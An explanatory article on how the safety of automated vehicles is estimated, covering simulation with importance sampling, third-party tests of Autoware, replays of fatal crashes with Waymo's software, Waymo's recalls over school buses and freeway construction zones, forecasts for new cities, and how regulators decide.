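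Suppose another driver runs a red light directly across a car's path once in a million miles on real roads, but once in a thousand miles in a simulator. Over a million simulated miles, the software meets this hazard 1,000 times and crashes 50 times. Each crash has a weight of 0.001, because the hazard is 1,000 times as common in the simulator. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 crashes per million miles, or one every 20 million miles. Fifty crashes are enough to estimate the rate to within about 28 percent. Collecting 50 on real roads would take a billion miles.

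Simulators apply this to whole trips by making the surrounding drivers misbehave more often. If a simulated driver would normally cut in at one opportunity in 10,000 but is made to do so at one in 10, a resulting crash gets a weight of one thousandth. If a second driver's staged mistake also contributes, the simulator multiplies the two weights.

Choosing which driver should misbehave, and when, is hard because nearly all driving is uneventful and a learning program gets little from it. Feng and colleagues described dense reinforcement learning in *Nature* in 2023. This technique removes the uneventful moments from the training data so that the simulated drivers learn from the few that matter. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) develops the technique further, and researchers at the University of Michigan have since built the technique into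 a test of a complete driving system.

A natural next step is to apply the same idea to public roads by sending test cars down the most difficult routes and giving less weight to what happens there. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had done this. The tester would have to know how much more common each combination of junctions, traffic, light, weather and other conditions was on the test route than in normal service.

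### When the natural frequency is wrong

Any error in p, the natural frequency, changes the estimate by the same factor. If drivers run red lights into the car's path once in 200,000 miles instead of once in a million, the true crash rate in the example is 0.25 per million miles, five times the estimate. Running a billion more simulated miles would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

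Measuring the frequency to within 20 percent requires 96 encounters, which means driving 96 million miles if there is one encounter per million miles. But any vehicle with good sensors can collect the encounters, whoever is driving it, and the resulting frequency can be used for every later version of the software until traffic changes. Crash counts, by contrast, have to start again whenever a new version drives differently enough.

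Omitting a hazard is worse than misjudging its frequency. If the simulator never produces a flooded street, crashes on flooded streets contribute nothing to the estimate. If it produces a dangerous situation only a tenth as often as it occurs on real roads, each crash in that situation counts as ten, so one or two such crashes can change the estimate substantially.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes a way to compare two automated cars without knowing how often each situation occurs. It measures what share of possible situations is dangerous for each car. A theorem in the paper states that, for highly automated cars, this ranks them in approximately the same way as their crash rates would. That can't be true of every pair of cars. Suppose one car fails in ten situations that each occur once in 100 million miles, and another fails in a single situation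 that occurs once in a million miles. The second car has the smaller dangerous share but crashes ten times as often. A measure without frequencies also can't be compared with a human crash rate, and that is the comparison most people want.

### The Michigan tests of Autoware

Outsiders can check little when a company tests its own software in its own simulator. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tests that a third party could run without knowing how the car works inside. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, mostly in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track.

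The first test resembles a driving examination, with 14 tasks. For each task, the researchers studied how people behave in recorded traffic. For example, they used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to work out how hard drivers brake when another car moves in front of them. They sorted the possible cut-ins by how hard the car would have to brake, discarded the trivial and physically impossible ones, and drew more test cases from the difficult end. The 14 tasks had 783 cases in total. The software drove each case three times and failed a task if it collided even once.

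Autoware passed 6 of the 14. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the car's lane | 71% | Fail |
| Vehicle turning left across the car's path | 56% | Fail |
| Making a left turn across oncoming traffic | 2.6% | Fail |
| Vehicle cutting in | 0% | Pass |
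| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 0% | Pass |

The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so these percentages aren't crash rates. The pass mark is also strict, since 7 collisions in 273 left turns count as a failure just as 78 in 99 pedestrian crossings do. The 14 tasks cover only crash types that make up 63 percent of the crashes reported in the surrounding county.

The second test does estimate a crash rate. The software drove about 3,500 laps of a route with traffic lights and roundabouts, among simulated drivers that the researchers had trained to create dangerous situations. After using importance sampling to correct for the extra danger, the researchers calculated a rate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles that they took from Michigan crash records.

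To check the simulated traffic, the researchers ran it without an automated car. It produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real figure, and a similar mix of crash types. This is a good check on the simulated crash rate, but weaker evidence about how real people would respond to an automated car that stops in odd places. The researchers also had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic's density or speed.

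The crash rate applies only to Autoware's driving decisions on simulated streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and dry weather. The researchers gave the software the exact position of every object, so they didn't test its ability to see. Autoware would probably do worse with its own cameras and sensors. Liu and colleagues don't present it as equal to commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result shows nothing about how safe those are.

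An earlier estimate for the same software gives some idea of the method's precision. *TeraSim* (2025), named after the simulator, reports 4.16 crashes per thousand miles against a human rate of 1.86 per million, a ratio of more than 2,000. Between the two publications, the estimate for the software fell 28 percent and the human benchmark rose 61 percent. A factor of two in the ratio hardly matters for a system this far behind human drivers, but it would determine whether a system that might be 20 percent better or worse than people was judged safer than them.

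The tests were more clearly successful at finding faults. In one roundabout, Autoware replanned its path and then stopped permanently when another car encroached slightly, but only if the two cars were in a particular position. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In other crashes, the self-driving car had the right of way and kept going into the path of a driver who obviously wasn't going to yield.

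Liu and colleagues also tested real cars on a track. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised) avoided a dummy car turning across its path in all five cases, and a dummy child stepping into the road in all five. They present this as showing that the test can be run on a commercial car. Ten passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

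Simulated hazards may not resemble those on real roads. Waymo's researchers instead used only crashes that had happened. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) identified all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, which lay within the area where Waymo ran its driverless service. They obtained usable records for 92, and an engineering firm that didn't know the purpose of the work reconstructed how each vehicle had moved.

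The researchers then replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software, one at a time. They distinguished the initiator, whose unexpected move began the crash, from the responder, who had to react to it. For example, a driver who turns left in front of oncoming traffic is an initiator, and the oncoming driver is a responder. They excluded motorcycles, heavy vehicles, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and a few other cases, which left 72 crashes with 91 drivers to replace.

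| Waymo's software in place of | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 | 3 |

The researchers timed each simulated car so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted, and started it far enough back to be driving normally before the other vehicle came into view. Without the timing adjustment, the test would have been too easy. If the original driver had been speeding, a simulated car keeping to the limit would have arrived later and missed the crash without having to react.

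When the software replaced the responding driver, it avoided 20 of the 32 crashes without braking harder than 0.5 g or swerving sharply, mostly by slowing early. It made four crashes less severe, reducing impact speeds by between 19 and 66 percent. In those four, another vehicle had turned left across the car's path. The software did not change the outcome of three crashes, and in all three someone hit the car from behind.

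Some of the assumptions may make the software look worse than it is. The other driver never reacts in the simulation, although real drivers often brake. The researchers also ran each case five times and kept the worst result. Other assumptions make the software look better. The simulated sensors always perform at their average level and never fail. Police records mostly leave out other traffic, so a van that might have hidden the turning car is missing. The researchers also reconstructed each crash in only one way, and they acknowledge that some outcomes were close to the line between a collision and a near miss.

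The perfect score as initiator deserves the most caution, because the sample includes only crashes in which a person made a fatal mistake. If ordinary drivers run one red light in 10,000, a different ordinary driver approaching each of the red lights that led to these deaths would also stop at nearly all of them. The sample also leaves out situations that people handle easily and the software gets wrong, because those left no fatal crash to reconstruct.

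The responder results suffer less from this, because the responder usually faced an emergency that anyone would have found difficult. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison fairer by testing the software against NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver. It used 16 conflicts from Chandler. These appear to be the 12 that the software had avoided only by urgent braking or steering and the 4 that it had made less severe, because the numbers match. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and the model driver 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, and the model driver by 84 percent. A difference of two crashes is too small to support a firm conclusion, but the model is an ideal driver that the researchers describe as not existing in the human population.

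The later road record broadly agrees with the 2021 simulations, which found that good driving does least to prevent front-to-rear collisions. By Waymo's count, its cars have reduced injury crashes at intersections much more than front-to-rear ones. The simulations did not predict the trouble with freeway construction zones.

### What the road still has to supply

Simulation can cheaply measure how often a car crashes when it meets a hazard, but not how many hazards it will meet per mile. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method by de Gelder and others that lists the situations in a car's operating area, estimates how many times an hour the car will meet each one, simulates its response, and adds up the expected failures. The hourly figures must come from recorded driving, and de Gelder's group concluded that more research is needed on which situations to list.

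How complete such a list is also depends on mileage. By the rule of three, a hazard that a fleet hasn't met in 50 million miles could still occur up to six times per 100 million miles. At that rate, if one in six encounters killed somebody, that hazard alone would cause nearly as many deaths per mile as the average American driver does. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo, before removing the driver, tries to assemble a representative sample of the conflicts its cars might face, drawing partly on its own test driving.

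Companies also need road data to check that their simulations are realistic. They rerun old recordings through new software, as Waymo does after a test driver takes over, which gets more use out of each recorded mile. But recordings from one set of sensors may not show what a different set would have seen, so a vehicle with different sensors needs new driving data. Even small errors in a simulator can change whether two cars collide. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* gives the company's view that neither simulation nor driving alone provides enough information to launch with confidence.

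Other road users are the hardest part to simulate, because they may behave differently around an automated car than around each other. Drivers seem to rear-end Waymo's cars less often than they rear-end human-driven cars, for example. A simulator whose drivers follow every car the same way would predict no difference, and only driving among real people can show whether there is one.

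## From past miles to future risk

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had been in 183 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about 34 more over the next 50 million miles, or anywhere from 21 to 46 allowing for chance. This projection assumes that the same system will drive those miles, in the same mix of streets, weather and traffic, and that one crash does not make another more likely. Using any published crash rate as a forecast requires these assumptions, none of which is exactly true.

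Past crash rates sometimes predict future ones well. At the end of 2025, Waymo's rate in Phoenix was 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, or about 40 crashes over 68.6 million miles, according to the Arizona Daily Star. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 14 more in the 23.5 million miles it drove there in the first half of 2026. Its later figures imply 12, so the old rate was a good forecast even though Waymo updated its software during those months.

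In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Nothing in the injury rate had indicated this problem. The newspaper found no Phoenix incidents related to freeway construction in the federal data, which record crashes.

### Many releases in one rate

Waymo's headline comparison pools all its driverless miles, whatever software the cars were running. On its safety page, the company argues that recent driving makes up most of the total because mileage has grown so fast, and that splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. Researchers have long done something similar with automatic emergency braking, where IIHS and others combine several manufacturers' systems to estimate the effect of the technology as a whole. Waymo says it assesses the safety of each new release separately, before deploying it.

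Most of the driving is indeed recent. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so nearly two-thirds of the June 2026 total was driven in the preceding year. The pooled rate is the right estimate of how Waymo's cars have affected road safety so far.

The pooled rate can hide a decline in safety, though. Suppose a new release doubled the injury crash rate and drove the next 50 million miles. It would have about 67 injury crashes instead of 34. But the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.78 per million miles, and the reported reduction would fall only from 82 to 79 percent.

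Low crash counts are also less of a problem than they were. At the pace of spring 2026, a release that stays in service for eight weeks covers about 31 million miles, over which the fleet should have about 21 injury crashes. A standard test at the 5 percent level would have a 97 percent chance of detecting a release twice as dangerous, and about a 60 percent chance of detecting one 50 percent more dangerous. Waymo says that it may examine shorter periods as mileage grows, and it already has enough injury crashes to do so, though not enough serious-injury crashes. A release that tripled the rate of serious-injury crashes would most likely still have one or none in eight weeks.

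Outsiders can't separate the crashes by software release themselves. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* covers 648 Waymo crashes from federal reports between June 2025 and April 2026, and about 99 percent of them have the same software label. Yet during that time Waymo rolled out at least two releases across its fleet, including one that introduced a fault and one meant to fix it.

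### One fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but a robotaxi fleet runs one piece of software, so a flaw in it is present in every car at once. A conventional recall often covers a batch of parts, some of which are sound, whereas Waymo's recall reports list the defect as present in 100 percent of affected vehicles.

| Report filed | Vehicles | What the software did |
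|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit obstacles in the road, causing minor crashes |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones |

The school-bus fault shows how a software update can introduce such a flaw. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which sets out Waymo's account, a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. On September 22 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo stopped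 for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off.

Police issued 12 citations for this behavior between September 25 and November 14. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, or roughly 14 million miles over that period, so it received nearly one citation per million miles. At that rate, it would have received more than 80 citations in its first 100 million miles.

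That comparison probably exaggerates the change. Few of the earlier miles were in Austin or Atlanta, where the complaints arose. The chronology in Waymo's recall report refers to "increased rates" of bus passings, which implies that the cars had sometimes passed buses before the release. Atlanta's schools counted nine passings from May 2025 onwards, which includes time before the release, according to Education Week (2026). Los Angeles's school district had documented none, but it could document only passings that somebody saw, while Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars. The release seems to have made an occasional error much more common.

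Waymo began sending out a fix on November 5 and had it in every affected car by November 17. No authority could retrain 3,000 human drivers in twelve days. This speed is the real advantage of shared software, but it helps only if the fix works. Austin school officials pointed to at least three more cases of Waymo cars passing school buses after the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). Federal investigators added another, from March 25, 2026, to their investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The safety researcher Phil Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully addressed the issue.

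At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on January 12. The car then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. So a past rate will hold only if the people who advise the cars, their training and their workload also stay the same.

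Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, and five had human drivers. Austin's school district recorded thousands of such violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Even with the fault, Waymo's cars may well have passed stopped buses less often per encounter than human drivers do, but the rates are unknown because nobody has published how often either group meets a stopped bus. Regulators still had reason to act, because this kind of fault is something a company can fix, unlike the habits of a city's drivers.

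### What shared faults do to the arithmetic

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones 13 times between April 11 and May 18, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). If those were 13 independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about half the observed rate to 1.7 times it. But one entry happened on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. If entries on the same day had a common cause, there were only three independent events, and the interval runs from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times it.

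For faults introduced by a software release, the sample size is closer to the number of releases than to the number of miles. Suppose that one release in 20 contains a fault that will cause 40 injury crashes before the company removes it. The company would still have a 60 percent chance of ten clean releases in a row, and at Waymo's recent pace those ten might cover 300 million miles. Ten clean releases would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only fault rates above about one release in four.

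The possibility of a shared fault weakens the forecast but doesn't overturn the comparison with human drivers. Over the 31 million miles of one release, human drivers would have about 117 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 21. A fault that added 40 would bring the fleet to 61, still about half the human figure. A shared fault would have to be severe or last a long time to cancel that advantage in injuries. The margin for deaths is much less certain, because the cars have not yet driven enough miles to establish an advantage.

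A trait that self-driving cars share is not necessarily a bug. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. The car was going less than 6 mph at impact, and the child's injuries were minor. According to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), Waymo estimates from its model that a human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

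That is good evidence that the car braked quickly. It may be weak evidence of how carefully the car was driving before the child appeared, because a model of how fast a person reacts presumably starts from the speed the car was already doing. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and it is examining whether the car was cautious enough for the place. The question matters beyond this crash because every car in the fleet presumably follows the same rules when approaching a school.

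### A fault that 100 million miles could not contain

A hypothetical fleet has driven 100 million miles in warm cities, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and no skids on ice. Its software miscalculates the stopping distance at one in 500 icy junctions, but no one knows this because the cars have never driven through an icy junction.

The company then opens in a northern city, where over the winter its cars meet an icy junction every 50 miles on average.

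- They slide through a junction once every 25,000 miles, or 40 times per million miles.
- If one slide in 20 injures somebody, ice adds 2 injury crashes per million miles.
- The winter rate in the new city is therefore 2.67, four times the old one.

By the rule of three, 100 million miles without a skid put the rate of skids below 0.03 per million miles. The rate in the new city is more than 1,300 times that limit. The limit was correct for the streets and weather that the fleet had driven in, but it did not cover ice. Pooling the data would also hide the problem, because a million winter miles would have raised the company's overall injury rate only from 0.67 to 0.69.

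A fault this common is easy to find if testing takes place in winter. California requires 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before driverless testing. If all of those miles are in winter, the chance of at least one slide is 86 percent. If the fault were a hundred times rarer, the chance would be 2 percent. The same distance driven in July would not reveal the fault at either rate.

### New cities

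On ordinary city streets, Waymo's safety record has carried over well from one city to another. Its injury crash rate in Los Angeles, where it is highest, is 1.7 times its rate in the city where it is lowest. If a sixth city resembled the other five as much as they resemble one another, it would have a one-in-six chance of having the highest rate. Waymo's rate there would have to be more than twice its Los Angeles rate to reach even the human rate in Phoenix, the lowest of the five human benchmarks.

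An insurer that has to set a price for a new city needs something more exact. The pricing study, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from credibility theory, the method that actuaries use to combine a customer's own record with everyone else's:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of driving. Phoenix has a weight of 0.46, so combining its own rate of 2.90 reported crashes per million miles with the four-city average of 5.59 gives 4.37. Austin has far fewer miles, so its weight is only 0.12.

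The study adds a way to base a new city's estimate more heavily on the cities it resembles. A small neural network learns which map cells are alike from their street layout, population, land use and human crash records. By this measure, Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix, while Boston and Miami resemble San Francisco. The model then predicts crash rates for Denver, Boston and Miami without using any robotaxi data from those cities. Waymo does drive in Miami, but the study had no reliable mileage figure for calculating a crash rate there, so it treated Miami as a new city.

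| City | Closest match | Predicted crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

The intervals are more useful than the central predictions. The upper end of Miami's interval is about 250 times the lower end, so an insurer can learn very little from the model about a city without usable data of its own. The central predictions look far too low, since none of the four cities in the data has fewer than 2.9 crashes per million miles. The formula for a new city leaves out the model's adjustment for the software version in use. Including it would multiply the predictions by about six, to between 4 and 7.

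The study also had to estimate each city's miles from its share of Waymo's cumulative total. This assigns too many miles to Phoenix, the oldest market, and too few to Austin, where driving roughly doubled in the first half of 2026. Austin's rate of 10.15, the highest of the four cities, should probably be closer to 6.

The study predicted each city's results from those of the other three. Predictions that assumed a single rate for every city were very poor. Letting the rate vary by city worked much better, but no measure of similarity between cities was clearly better than treating them all as equally alike. The study calculates that it would take about twelve cities to tell whether any measure is better. Waymo already operates in 15 but publishes mileage for only five.

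Boston's match with San Francisco also shows a limit of the method. The similarity measure doesn't include weather, and the model's separate weather terms cover rain and fog but not snow. None of the five cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so no statistical method could estimate a crash rate for snowy winters from their records.

### Freeways and floods

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, after years of driving on city streets. After the Phoenix incidents of April 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it had added some precautions. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the closure or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped all its freeway service, which then covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

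The company told Fox Business, in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, that its cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Over the 38 days from the first incident to the last, that would be about 380,000 encounters, in which the cars wrongly entered a zone 13 times. All 13 errors were on freeways, so the error rate there was higher than the overall rate. If freeways accounted for 1 percent of the encounters, the cars made an error in about one of every 300 there. Their experience with city roadworks did not fully transfer to freeways.

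Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. Nineteen weeks later, on November 5, three cars entered the closure near Burlingame that led to California's ban. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo has not published how many closures the cars met in those 19 weeks, so it is unclear how strongly that period suggested that the fix had worked.

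Flood incidents followed a similar pattern. On April 20, an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed and drove on. That same day, the company narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate. A month later, flash floods in Atlanta caught several of them, and one needed recovery. A storm puts many cars into the same rare situation within an hour, so even a slight weakness in the software would lead to clusters of incidents.

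### When more traffic cancels a lower rate

A safer car can still leave a city with more crashes if it leads to enough extra driving. If robotaxis cut the crash rate per mile by a fraction A, the total stays the same when the miles grow by

g = A ÷ (1 − A)

| Fewer crashes per mile | Growth in miles that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 82% | 456% |
| 95% | 1,900% |

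Waymo says it prevents more than 80 percent of crashes in its main categories, so traffic would have to grow by over 80 percent to cancel the gain. That understates the growth needed, because with an 80 percent lower crash rate, miles driven would have to rise fivefold, an increase of 400 percent.

That calculation assumes that robotaxis take over existing driving and then add to it. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk mostly adds car crashes, however good the software is. Waymo drives about 1.9 miles for each passenger mile, including empty driving, and those 1.9 miles together carry roughly a third of the injury risk of one mile driven by a person. The total number of injury crashes therefore falls as long as more than about a third of passenger miles replace somebody's driving. This seems likely, but the margin is much smaller than the one in the table.

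If a fleet were only 25 percent safer per mile than human drivers, its 1.9 miles would carry as much risk as 1.4 miles driven by people, and injuries would rise even if every passenger had previously driven. If every passenger had previously taken an Uber, injuries would fall slightly, because Uber drivers also cover many miles empty.

Waymo cites studies in which shared self-driving cars reduce total traffic. Any such reduction depends on how people and companies use the cars. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, so its current service shows little sign of reducing traffic.

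### Who decides, and on what evidence

A developer that wants to enter a new domain has no driverless record there, so it has to make a safety case, an argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, broken down by type of hazard with evidence for each. Waymo uses its road record to check this process. It argues that if releases that passed have done well on the road, the process should give similar results in new places.

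By that standard the recalls count as well, because every faulty release had passed Waymo's validation. The construction-zone recall was the sixth for Waymo's fleet, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Waymo also validated its school-bus fix before release, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses. Waymo's process has let through faults that embarrassed the company and put people at risk, but so far none large enough to show in the injury rate on city streets. The city record doesn't show whether the process works equally well for freeways.

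The US government does not approve driving software before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates and seeks recalls afterwards. In the school-bus case, NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, and Waymo filed the recall on December 10, more than three weeks after every car had the new software.

California approves self-driving cars in stages. A company needs permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service, and the state must approve any larger operating domain. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved an expansion that included San Diego and Sacramento in November 2025, and Waymo then asked the utilities regulator to accept a revised passenger safety plan. Under the rules of April 2026, companies must also answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an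 area within two minutes of an order, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The November ban shows why approval by domain is useful, since the DMV could close the freeways to Waymo without stopping its city service.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. Comparing self-driving cars with all drivers, including drunk ones, bears on the second aim. It doesn't settle the first, because a car could do better than the average driver and still make mistakes a careful driver wouldn't, such as passing a stopped school bus.

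United Nations rules, which many countries outside North America apply, use a similar standard. Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its motorway lane, tests whether the system avoids the collisions that a competent and careful driver could have avoided. A UN working group has since drafted broader rules for automated driving that combine a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management and monitoring after release. None of these rules specifies how many miles would be enough.

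### Deploying early or waiting

Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The study's reasoning is simple but has weak points.

If robotaxis did a tenth of the driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, and were 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 in ten years. If a version 90 percent safer were ready by then, it would save 3,600 lives a year. A country that waited for the safer version would have 4,000 more deaths than one that started with the first.

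This assumes that early release doesn't change when the better version arrives. If the experience brings that version forward by a year, the benefit nearly doubles. If a terrible crash leads to a ban that delays it by two years, the country loses 7,200 lives, and early release is the worse choice if the chance of such a ban is above 56 percent. Such a setback is plausible. Teoh and colleagues observe that two crashes, Uber's in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes. Uber's poor supervision and Cruise's incomplete reporting contributed a good deal to these outcomes, so a company has some control over this risk.

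It is also hard to know that the cars are 10 percent safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a test would need about 51 billion miles to show a 10 percent reduction in deaths. A government that approves such a fleet is betting that the cars are safer at all. If they turned out to be 10 percent more dangerous, they would cause 4,000 more deaths over ten years instead of preventing that many, and some of the dead would be pedestrians who never chose to take part.

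Waymo's city service is no longer a borderline case in this debate because its injury rate is so far below that of human drivers. Freeways are closer to borderline because they have fewer crashes per mile to prevent than city streets, and Waymo has driven too few miles on them to measure its injury rate there. A few months' delay on freeways would probably result in few additional injuries, while one collision with a road crew could shut down the company's city service as well.
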